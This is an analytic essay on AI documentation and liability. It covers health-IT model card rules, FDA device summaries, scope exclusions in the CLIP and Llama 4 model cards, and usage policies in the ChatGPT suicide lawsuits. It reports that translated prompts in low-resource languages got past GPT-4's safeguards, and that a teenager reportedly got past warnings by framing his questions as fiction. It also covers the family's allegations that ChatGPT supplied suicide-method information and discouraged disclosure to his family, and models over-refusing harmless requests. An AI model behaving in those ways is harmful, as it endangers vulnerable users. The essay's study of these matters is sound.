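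In November 2024, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes health systems and technology companies, published a draft model card that it says helps developers meet the HTI-1 criteria (CHAI, 2024). CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template* (2024) has fields for the target patients, for "cautioned out-of-scope settings and use cases", and for results on usefulness, fairness and safety. For each result, the developer describes the test data, explains how it validated the tool and interprets the result.

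The explanation makes the card more useful to a hospital than an accuracy figure alone. If the developer describes its test data honestly, a children's hospital can see, for example, that the system was tested only on adults. But the card is voluntary, and the template doesn't set a minimum score or require an outside test. Unless a buyer insists on both exclusions and results, a developer can describe the exclusions in detail and say little about the results.

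### Why ONC is ending the requirement

ONC proposed HTI-5 in December 2025, less than a year after developers had to start supplying the 31 facts. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven others, including the one with what ONC now called the "model card" requirements. The law firm Reed Smith reported that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

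The final rule, issued on 26 October 2026, was less sweeping. It cuts 14 criteria (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still removes all 31 facts about predictive tools and the duty to manage their risks. The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*), but that figure covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the model cards cost.

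Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons for the final rule. ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered algorithm safety a matter for FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination in health care.

The first reason is weaker than it sounds. A doctor on a night shift has no time to study a model's training data, and HTI-1 never required the software to show the cards to every doctor. Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards, and some argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy AI tools and check their safety. Low use at the bedside is weak evidence that the cards didn't help those staff choose better tools, though the cards' supporters had no strong evidence that they did.

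Leaving the matter to other regulators also creates gaps. FDA does not review many of the predictive tools in health record software, because they do not count as medical devices. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Hospitals will often need help from a tool's vendor to do this, but HTI-5 removes the vendor's federal duty to disclose much of the relevant information.

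The California Attorney General (2026) wrote to ONC about the proposal and compared the model card to a nutrition label. The American College of Physicians (2026) warned that doctors would find it harder to tell whether a tool suited their patients. It also worried that vendors might charge extra for features that certification had required. The College suggested that if ONC wanted to change the system, it should replace it with one that had stricter requirements for riskier tools.

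The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) proposed keeping the disclosures and adding continuous monitoring. The monitoring would address the biggest weakness in HTI-1, which is that a developer can describe a monitoring process without having any results from the hospital using its tool. Records of what happens after release can reveal problems that a model card would miss. Nonalgorithmic gives the example of a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, raising the total to 84%.

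Hospitals can still demand the 31 facts when they negotiate contracts, and a large hospital group may get them. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff to judge the answers. Some developers will probably keep publishing the cards they have already written, but developers will no longer have to write a card for a new tool or update an old one.

### What FDA's summaries reveal about test patients

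Makers of AI tools that count as medical devices, such as software for finding tumours in scans, usually get the FDA's permission by showing that their tool is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The FDA then publishes a summary of the evidence, which is often the only detailed account of the testing available to hospitals.

The summaries of AI devices authorised by FDA seldom describe the test patients well. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covered the summaries of 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% reported the patients' race or ethnicity, and 81.6% did not give their ages.

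Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* and found clinical performance studies for 505 of them (56%). Of those 505, 29% had results by sex and 23% addressed age groups. For most devices with a clinical study, then, a hospital could not tell from the summary whether the device worked equally well in men and women.

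A company may have data that its public summary leaves out. Companies send FDA far more than the agency publishes, and reviewers may have seen a breakdown by age or race, but hospitals can't use results they never see. In January 2025, FDA proposed in draft guidance that companies describe their test patients more fully and include a model card in the public summary. Draft guidance isn't binding, but companies often follow FDA's advice because they want to avoid delays in review.

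About four out of five of these summaries don't give patients' ages, so a reader often can't tell whether a device was tested on any children. The device's label may also omit age, leaving a hospital to guess whether the developer intended the device for children. This can matter a great deal for software that reads X-rays, because a model trained on adults can mistake the normal features of a child's growing bones for abnormalities.

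Device makers have much weaker duties towards children than drug companies do. Makers of the highest-risk devices must tell FDA which groups of children have the disease the device is meant for, if that information is readily available, but they do not have to test the device on those children. Most AI devices go through a less demanding route, and their makers do not have even that duty. A developer can therefore sell a device for adults only, and doctors can still choose to use it on a child.

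### DermaSensor and the missing melanomas

The FDA has sometimes authorised a device despite limited evidence for some patients and ordered the company to collect more. In January 2024, it did so for DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps primary care doctors decide whether to send a patient to a skin specialist. The doctor holds it against a suspicious mole or other mark, and it measures how light scatters in the skin. Software then recommends either investigating the spot further or monitoring it.

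The main trial included more than 1,000 patients at 22 primary care centres. DermaSensor flagged 96% of the 224 skin cancers. It also flagged about four in five of the harmless spots, so a flag was weak evidence of cancer. A reassuring result was more informative, because about 97% of unflagged spots were harmless.

These averages are weak evidence of how well the device works on patients with dark skin. Melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, is much rarer in Black Americans than in white Americans, so an ordinary trial will include very few Black patients with melanoma. The device might also perform differently, because pigment absorbs light, as it does with a pulse oximeter, and because melanomas in people with dark skin more often appear on the palms, on the soles or under the nails.

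FDA authorised DermaSensor for doctors who are not dermatologists to use on patients aged 40 and over, and only on spots that a doctor already considers suspicious. The authorised use does not include screening healthy skin or relying on the device as the only basis for a diagnosis. But it does not exclude patients by skin colour. FDA instead required the company to test the device after launch in groups representative of the US population, including groups with few melanomas in the earlier studies.

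This was better than only adding "not established in patients with dark skin" to the label, which would not have required the company to find out whether the warning was necessary. Excluding these patients could also have denied them a helpful device. Melanoma in Black patients is often advanced by the time doctors diagnose it, so a tool that prompts earlier referral could especially help them.

However, the company could sell the device before gathering the evidence the order required. In the meantime, doctors using it on patients with dark skin had to rely on results that came mostly from people with lighter skin. Drug companies' long delays with required paediatric studies are a reason for caution about such orders.

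The new study also needs enough melanomas, which enrolling a representative group of patients does not guarantee. If the device catches all 10 melanomas found in Black patients, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). To rule out a rate below 95%, the device would have to catch about 59 melanomas without a miss. Roughly one in 100,000 Black Americans is diagnosed with melanoma each year, so a study in ordinary clinics could take a very long time to find that many.

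The company could find cases faster by recruiting from specialist cancer centres. But those patients may have larger or more obvious melanomas than those a primary care doctor sees, which could make the device look better than it is. A convincing study would have to report results separately for patients with dark skin, give the number of melanomas behind each figure and include early cases. A single accuracy figure for a more diverse group could satisfy a demand for representative testing but leave a doctor unsure whether to trust a reassuring result in a Black patient.

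## Model cards that rule languages and uses out of scope

HTI-1 made a version of the model card compulsory for some hospital software, but AI researchers first proposed it as a voluntary practice. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page document with each model they release. Companies had sold face recognition systems that made more mistakes on darker-skinned women, and these faults were discovered only after the systems had failed real users. The companies had published little about what the systems were for or how well they worked on different people.

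### The purpose of the scope fields

Developers use the intended use section of a model card to state what they built the model for and who should use it. They also list out-of-scope uses, a field that Mitchell and colleagues modelled on the warning labels on food and toys. This list should cover uses that people might easily try by mistake and suggest a better model where one exists. Developers of a black-and-white image classifier, for example, could direct people with colour images to their colour classifier. Developers can define the intended use as broadly or narrowly as they like, so a plant recognition model might be intended for the whole world or only for the Pacific Northwest.

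Mitchell and colleagues did not want a narrow scope to excuse developers from testing. Most of a model card was for test results, broken down by factors such as age, sex and skin type. Developers were to name the factors likely to affect performance, name the ones they had tested, and explain any difference between the two lists. If a company built a model for a workplace where most people were alike, Mitchell and colleagues suggested also testing it on people from outside it, such as children and the elderly. In the card's last section, developers were to say whether the test data left out any relevant group.

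Their two sample cards show why the results matter. The first is for a smile detector intended particularly for younger audiences. The results show that when the detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. A reader who saw only the intended use would not learn this. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that further training on pictures of older men might help, which would be a step towards earned coverage.

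The other card describes a toxic-comment classifier made by the technology company Jigsaw. The classifier's first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but the fifth treated different groups much more evenly. Users had noticed the problem and Jigsaw had worked on it before the card existed, so the card did not cause the improvement. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that writing a card for every release would help developers find such faults earlier.

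"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it. The paper says that anyone is unlikely to standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results soon, and it recommends outside audits as well.

### Why "untested" is better than silence

A developer that has tested its model only in English has good reason to say so. Proper safety testing in another language needs people who know that language and its culture, and a small research team cannot find them for hundreds of languages. If the team had to test every language first, it might never release the model.

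If a developer doesn't state which languages it tested, users may assume that it tested theirs. People in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment were similarly not sceptical enough about missing information. A company building an Albanian chatbot can tell from the words "tested only in English" that it needs to run its own tests.

*Building Trust* (2024), a paper on AI security and safety, proposes a "Scope" field for known problems that a developer cannot or does not intend to fix. A developer might state, for instance, that its model has no protections and that attacks using malicious prompts are therefore out of scope. Companies using the model would know that they had to add protections, and researchers would not waste time reporting a fault the developer already knew about.

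The out-of-scope field of a model card does not show whether a developer cannot fix a problem or does not want to. A company could rule out Albanian, for example, and then dismiss complaints about unsafe answers in that language without saying how hard those answers would be to prevent. An exclusion is more useful if the developer also says whether it tested the excluded use and what it found.

### CLIP and the ban on deployment

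In January 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model that measures how well text matches an image. Users can sort pictures into categories of their choice just by typing the category names. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP put every deployed use out of scope, "whether commercial or not". It also advised against experimental uses, such as image search in a restricted setting, unless the user had tested the model thoroughly on that task with a fixed set of categories.

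OpenAI had a good technical reason for this. CLIP's performance varied a great deal with the categories a user chose. When OpenAI used it to sort photographs of people into categories that included crimes and animals, the results differed significantly by race and gender, and those differences changed with the categories used. OpenAI could not test every set of categories in advance, so it made sense to ask users to test their own.

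In CLIP's model card, OpenAI also ruled out surveillance and facial recognition, however well the model performed, because there were too few norms and checks to ensure fair use. It said people should use CLIP only in English because it had not deliberately trained or evaluated the model in other languages.

People still used CLIP widely. In August 2026, more than five years after its release, one version had 6.4 million downloads in a month on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Downloads are a poor measure of out-of-scope use, because an automated system may download the same file many times and research use was within scope. But some of the use was clearly deployment. The first version of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator released in 2022, used part of CLIP to interpret users' prompts.

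OpenAI had no practical way to enforce the exclusion in CLIP's model card, because anyone could download the model and run it on their own computer. The card may still have persuaded some people to test CLIP first or choose another model, but download figures cannot show whether it did. CLIP is also not a clear case of scope narrowing, because OpenAI presented it as a research model from the start and had no earlier claim to withdraw.

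Other developers have copied OpenAI's wording. The Hugging Face card for PLIP, a related model for images of diseased tissue, repeats the exclusion of any deployed use almost word for word. OpenAI based that exclusion on its own tests of CLIP, so readers cannot tell from it what PLIP's developers tested.

### Llama 4 and its twelve languages

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 in two sizes, Scout and Maverick, which anyone who accepts the licence can download. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists the supported languages as Arabic, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Users can give the model up to five images at once, but Meta supports image understanding only in English.

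*Out-of-Scope Language and Image Use* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, preserves the relevant part of Meta's model card for Llama 4. Developers may adapt the model to other languages but are responsible for ensuring this use is safe. Meta tested the model with up to five images, and developers who use more should run their own tests and reduce any risks they find.

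The copy of the model card on Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* lists unsupported languages as out of scope, alongside illegal uses. But Meta tells developers in its FAQ that they may adapt the model to unlisted languages if they follow its licence and acceptable-use policy. The language limit is therefore not a ban, and mainly makes other developers responsible for testing. By contrast, Meta's licence terms do exclude EU users from its multimodal models.

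Meta trained the model on far more languages than it supports, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes:

| Llama 4 | Number of languages |
|--|--|
| In the training text | 200 |
| Supported for text | 12 |
| Supported for understanding images | 1 |

Gathering text in a language is much easier than checking that a model answers safely in it, so some gap between training languages and supported languages is reasonable. But training on so many languages makes it more likely that the model can hold a conversation in an unsupported language. Meta has not published the share of training text in each language, so outsiders cannot tell which of the other 188 the model handles well.

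Meta even used an unsupported language to demonstrate what Llama 4 could do. Its published results, reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, include a test of translation between English and Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with very few speakers. The model first reads a book about the language, so the test measures how well it learns from a long document, not how safe it is. Still, publishing the result shows that Meta was willing to advertise abilities outside the stated scope.

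The list of supported languages has also grown, from eight in Llama 3.1 to twelve in Llama 4. The company doesn't appear to be narrowing its scope over time, although the longer list doesn't show how thoroughly Meta tested the added languages.

### Who used Llama 4 in other languages

Meta put Llama 4 into WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram Direct and the Meta.ai website, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*. In 2025 Meta told researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) that its Meta AI assistant had 1 billion monthly users across its apps. But it did not say how many were in each country or which languages they used, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the use fell outside the 12 languages.

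Meta cannot pass responsibility to another developer for its own apps, because it chose to put the model in them. It may have restricted the assistant to certain languages or added filters for others. Someone chatting in WhatsApp is unlikely to have read the model card, so its warning would not have made them more careful.

### Safety in languages with less testing

A model can be less safe in a particular language in two ways. It may give an ordinary user a harmful answer, or attackers may use the language to get around its safeguards. The best-known evidence about attacks is from 2023, when researchers used Google Translate to translate harmful English requests into languages with little training data. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), which introduces a set of safety tests in Albanian, reports that the translated requests got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. The rate was below 15% in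 languages with plenty of data, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research.

GPT-4 is an old model, so the 79% does not show how current models perform. But according to the review, later work consistently finds that models are less safe and follow instructions less reliably in languages with less data.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) compared models in 12 Indic languages, which more than 1.2 billion people speak. Hindi is the only one on Meta's list of supported languages for Llama 4. When models received the same prompt in different languages, the safety judgments agreed only 12.8% of the time. Some models refused harmless requests in less common scripts, while others failed to flag unsafe text, so the low agreement does not mean that most of the answers were dangerous.

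Although these overall figures do not show how safe Llama 4 is in Bengali or Albanian, they support Meta's decision not to promise safety in languages it had not tested. But they also suggest that speakers of those languages had the most to gain from testing. Speakers of supported languages may not be well protected either. An earlier study of 10 languages, also described in *AlbanianLLMSafety*, found that all four models it tested gave significantly more unsafe answers to non-English questions.

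Public tests such as these can make it cheaper for a developer to expand its scope. They reduce *T* in the earlier cost comparison because the developer does not have to write all the questions itself, but it still has to fix the faults it finds.

### What most model cards contain

The CLIP and Llama cards are unusually detailed. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), collected all 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024. They found at least one section about risks, limitations, bias, misuse or out-of-scope uses in 14% of the cards. About 300,000 other models had no card.

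About 85% of those sections lacked any real information about risks, usually because the developer had left the website's template unfilled. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, described a risk, and the researchers had 2,672 left after removing duplicates.

Rao and colleagues compared these cards with an earlier collection from October 2022, which *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined. About 17% of the 32,111 cards in that collection had a section on risks, and about 13% described a risk. The number of cards describing a risk therefore more than doubled in under two years, but their share fell sharply because the total grew much faster. They suspect that many newer models are adapted from well-known ones by developers who reuse the original text.

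Smaller and later studies give different percentages. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60%. Developers often mentioned limitations but rarely explained them in depth, even though the sample may have contained more prominent models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examined 97,940 models and found documented technical limitations for 17% and a safety risk assessment for 10%. Many models on Hugging Face are hobby projects that few people use, so these averages do not show how well the largest companies document their models.

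Developers who described risks were often vague. One wrote that a model "makes mistakes", which is true of every model. Others gave more helpful warnings, for example that a model could not handle texts longer than 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Many told users not to rely on the model for medical or legal decisions.

Rao and colleagues also compared the risks that developers listed with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports about harm from AI:

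| Type of risk | Share of risks listed by developers | Share of recorded incidents |
|--|--|--|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Technical failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 2% |

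The largest gap is in malicious use, such as a scam that used fake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. Developers may overlook these risks because they depend on other people's decisions. Stating an intended use does little to reduce them, since a fraudster will ignore a statement that fraud is out of scope.

The comparison is limited because the database covers all kinds of AI, including warehouse robots, while most models on Hugging Face process language. News reports also cover dramatic events more than slow or hidden harms. Rao and colleagues used a language model to sort the risks, and its labels matched human labels about 83% of the time in one check. The difference between 4% and 22% is probably too large for sorting errors to explain, but a developer should not expect its own model's risks to match those in the database.

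### Whether the documents make products safer

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, doubt that documenting models does much for safety and describe it as a risk-reduction ritual whose benefits nobody has validated. In their view, safety depends on the whole system around a model, including the people who run it, the company's incentives and the setting in which people use it.

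Boeing argued to regulators that a new flight system on the 737 MAX was safe because a similar one had worked in a military tanker. But the two systems differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and fatal accidents followed. A chatbot company would make a similar mistake if it relied on English test results when it launched in Bengali.

This is an argument for stating clearly what a developer tested, as long as someone acts on the information. Kroll and colleagues draw mainly on past disasters and do not measure what happens when a company publishes a model card. Their evidence shows that paperwork can give false confidence, but not that model cards usually do.

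### Earning a point by offering nothing

A transparency ranking can also reward a developer for admitting that it does not do something. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions. The last was whether a developer published documentation to help others use its model responsibly. A developer could earn the point by publishing guidelines or instructions for reducing risks, or by stating that it provided no such documentation, for example because it offered the model "as is" and left responsibility to those who built on it.

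*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025, rewrote many of the questions but kept the one on responsible use. According to the scoring notes in the Stanford CRFM report on Meta, a developer still gets the point for stating that it has no documentation. Elsewhere in the index, a developer can earn a point by disclosing that no outside organisation evaluated its model before release, or that it does not enforce its acceptable-use policy.

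This is a sensible way to measure transparency, because a customer who learns that a developer offers no guidance can look for it elsewhere or choose another model. But the index gives one sentence the same credit as a detailed guide, so a high score is not evidence that a developer acts responsibly.

Meta earned the point for responsible use with an actual guide for developers, not with this shortcut. It missed more than a dozen other points that it could have earned by stating that it lacked a policy, a safeguard or some information. It had the chance to make these statements, because it submitted its own report to the index (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Some of them would have been false, because Meta does take steps to reduce risks. In other cases, Meta may have thought that the bad publicity or legal risk from an admission outweighed the point. For example, telling users that nobody enforces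 the rules is probably more embarrassing than telling them that a language is unsupported.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta's fell by 29 points. The new questions make the two years hard to compare, but Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding information they had once published. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies disclosed especially little about how people used their models after release. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether an exclusion changed how people used a model.

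### Narrow scope without a mandate

OpenAI published the CLIP model card in 2021, when no disclosure mandate required it. Meta released Llama 4 before the EU's main duties for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 took effect. Both companies still excluded uses they had not tested, so disclosure mandates cannot be the only reason developers state a narrow scope.

Developers may also rule out languages and uses to give users an honest warning, protect their reputation or prepare a defence against lawsuits. In the earlier cost comparison, *d*, the share of liability that a disclaimer removes, can be above zero even if the law doesn't require the developer to publish anything. A company may also write a card with future rules in mind, so voluntary cards are not completely free of legal influence.

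If a developer excludes Albanian in a report required by SB 53, that alone does not show that the law caused the exclusion. Better evidence would come from comparing the report with the developer's earlier cards and with cards from similar developers that the law does not cover, and from checking whether the developer had stopped testing Albanian or had never tested it.

A mandate could make narrow scope statements more common by forcing developers to fill in fields they now leave blank. Hugging Face's template asked developers to describe risks, but nearly 53,000 cards contained the unfilled template in 2024. If the law required an answer, many of those developers would probably choose the quickest one, as drug companies did when they added the standard sentence about children to their labels after 1994.

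## Usage policies as a defence in the ChatGPT lawsuits

Developers write model cards mainly for other developers, while chatbot users agree to terms of use, which usually include an acceptable-use policy. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT, require anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission, and forbid using it for suicide or self-harm. When families sued OpenAI over the deaths of people who had used ChatGPT, the company cited these rules in its defence.

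Older cases about cars and machinery suggest some limits on how much liability a company can avoid this way (*d* in the earlier cost comparison).

### What the policy does as a contract

If a user breaks an AI company's acceptable-use policy, the company can refuse requests, suspend the account or close it. A business that builds an app on the company's model usually has to follow the policy too, and may have to cover the company's costs if the app leads to a lawsuit. A company can use these powers to enforce the exclusions in its policy.

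The contract protects the company much less against a claim for physical injury. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the California Supreme Court held that a car dealer could not escape strict liability for a defective car by limiting its liability in the sales contract. California also lets minors cancel most contracts, and if a minor dies, the heirs can cancel. But a court may consider a usage policy as evidence of what the company told users and what it expected them to do.

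### Warnings, design and misuse

A manufacturer must warn people about dangers that it knew of, or could have known of from the science of the time. A usage rule counts as a warning only if it describes the danger. The rule "Do not use this chatbot for self-harm" prohibits a use but does not warn users that the chatbot's safeguards may weaken during a long conversation, a problem that OpenAI acknowledged after the first suit. The person at risk may also never see a rule deep in the terms of use.

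A product's design can be defective even if its warnings are good. California has two tests, and a design that fails either one is defective. The first requires a product to be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The second requires the benefits of the design to outweigh its risks. According to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a warning generally does not excuse a maker that could reasonably have chosen a safer design. For example, a company that could cheaply fit a guard to a table saw cannot rely on a sticker telling people to keep their fingers away from the blade.

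Makers can also argue that the injured person misused the product. Under California's standard jury instructions, this is a complete defence only if the maker proves that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the jury should therefore treat it as the sole cause of the harm. Printing "for sitting only" on a chair would not by itself protect the chair company from liability to someone hurt while standing on it to change a light bulb, because that use is foreseeable.

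A user's misuse may still reduce the damages a maker pays, even if the maker could have foreseen it. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the California Supreme Court allowed juries in strict liability cases to reduce damages in proportion to the injured person's share of the fault. If a jury assigns 30% of the fault to an injured user, the company pays 70% of the damages.

A company has a reason to forbid risky uses even if it expects courts to give the rule little weight. In the earlier hypothetical comparison, a disclaimer that removes 30% of liability and loses 2% of revenue costs the developer $3.9 million, compared with $5 million for testing. The lost revenue may be close to zero, because few customers leave over a clause they have not read.

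A detailed list of forbidden uses can also help the plaintiffs. By naming a use, a company shows that it expected some people to try it, which makes it harder to argue that the use was unforeseeable.

Courts are still working out how these rules apply to software. According to the legal guide Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), they tend to look at particular features, such as warnings, default settings and safeguards, rather than ask whether software in general is a product. The guide adds that even a company that wins may first have to hand over records of its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments. Casper and colleagues expect this kind of exposure to make developers more careful.

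### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company.

That autumn the family's law firm, Edelson PC, expanded the case in its *First Amended Complaint*, which makes seven claims. Four concern defective design and failure to warn, each under strict liability and negligence. The others are for unfair business practices, wrongful death, and the losses Adam suffered before he died.

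The family says Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They allege that it gave him information about suicide methods, offered to draft a suicide note and discouraged him from letting his family find out. They also allege that OpenAI designed the model, GPT-4o, to encourage emotional dependence, for example by remembering personal details and agreeing with users too readily.

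The most important allegations for the misuse defence concern OpenAI's instructions to the model. According to the family, early versions of ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI told the model to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard and not to end the conversation, but also not to encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. If the family is right, OpenAI forbade people in its terms to use ChatGPT for self-harm while instructing the model to continue conversations about it.

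The family also says that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing stopped the conversations or alerted his parents. They argue that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT safer, because it already refused some requests involving copyrighted material.

These facts would be strong evidence that OpenAI foresaw conversations about suicide, but weaker evidence that a flat refusal is the safest response. Someone in crisis may have nobody else to talk to at that moment, and a chatbot that stops replying could leave them worse off. The family cites a group of clinicians who recommended a middle course, in which the chatbot immediately says that it is not human and cannot give the support the person needs, and directs them to people who can.

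### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI argued that, to the extent the death had any identifiable cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (Tangermann, *OpenAI Says Boy's Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*). This wording covers both the complete defence, which requires the misuse to be unforeseeable, and the partial one.

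Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* reports that OpenAI said Raine broke three rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. TechSpot reports that the company also cited a term telling users not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of facts.

The rule about parental permission seems the weakest basis for a complete defence. Millions of teenagers use ChatGPT for homework, and a company that does not check for permission can expect many of them not to have it. The rule about relying on ChatGPT's output also fits the case poorly, because the family mainly complains about encouragement and emotional dependence, not factual mistakes.

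The rule against bypassing safeguards gives OpenAI a better argument. The company says Adam got past warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was creating a fictional character. A jury might assign more fault to a user who worked hard to defeat strong protections. If a simple excuse was enough, though, the family can argue that the protections were badly designed. Much depends on the full transcripts, which the two sides describe differently. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal.

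OpenAI's other main argument, which does not depend on its terms, is that ChatGPT did not cause the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company says that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he got information about suicide from other sources.

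Under California law, the family has to prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor, not that it was the only cause. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts would not settle that question, because they could also have made him more vulnerable to what the chatbot wrote. The referrals to help are evidence that some safeguards worked as designed, but also that the software repeatedly detected signs of danger while the conversations went on.

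The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI blamed Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". In legal terms, he was arguing that Adam's use of ChatGPT was ordinary, so the misuse defence should not apply.

### What courts had decided by December 2026

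The Raine case had not gone to trial by early December 2026, and no court had publicly ruled on whether OpenAI's terms supported a misuse defence. In February a judge had grouped it with 11 other suits so that one court could manage them all. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over.

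The group then grew quickly. In July there were about two dozen suits, and the families' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Swift thought the litigation could last for years. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that in August Judge Ethan Schulman chose the lawyers to lead the families' side. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

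Other courts have made only preliminary decisions. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over two deaths allegedly linked to ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the state cases would not resolve all of the federal suit's claims. Seeborg did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible.

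A case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, got further. Megan Garcia sued it and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss most of her claims, including those that treated the app's design as a product. But the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

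In a case where a user attacked other people, OpenAI has also argued that it could not foresee the harm. A woman sued the company over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's response that it had no way of knowing his plans and owed no one a warning that might have stopped him. This argument is different from saying that the gunman broke OpenAI's rules. The victims never agreed to OpenAI's terms, and a company that foresees violence in general may still be unable to predict a particular crime.

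### How a privacy law produced age limits

Online services used minimum ages long before chatbots existed. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998, requires the operators of some services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children, and to general services whose operators actually know a user is under 13.

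Checking parents' consent costs money and puts some families off. Many general-audience services, including Facebook, instead banned children under 13 in their terms and asked new users for a date of birth. A child who gave a false date could join, and the company could say it did not know the child's real age. COPPA did not require them to investigate users' ages, so a company that learned less about its users had fewer duties.

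danah boyd, Eszter Hargittai and colleagues (2011) measured how well this worked in *Why parents help their children lie to Facebook about age*. They surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14 in July 2011. Facebook's minimum age was 13, but many parents of younger children said their child had an account:

| Child's age | Parents who said the child had a Facebook account |
|--|--|
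| 10 | 19% |
| 11 | 32% |
| 12 | 55% |

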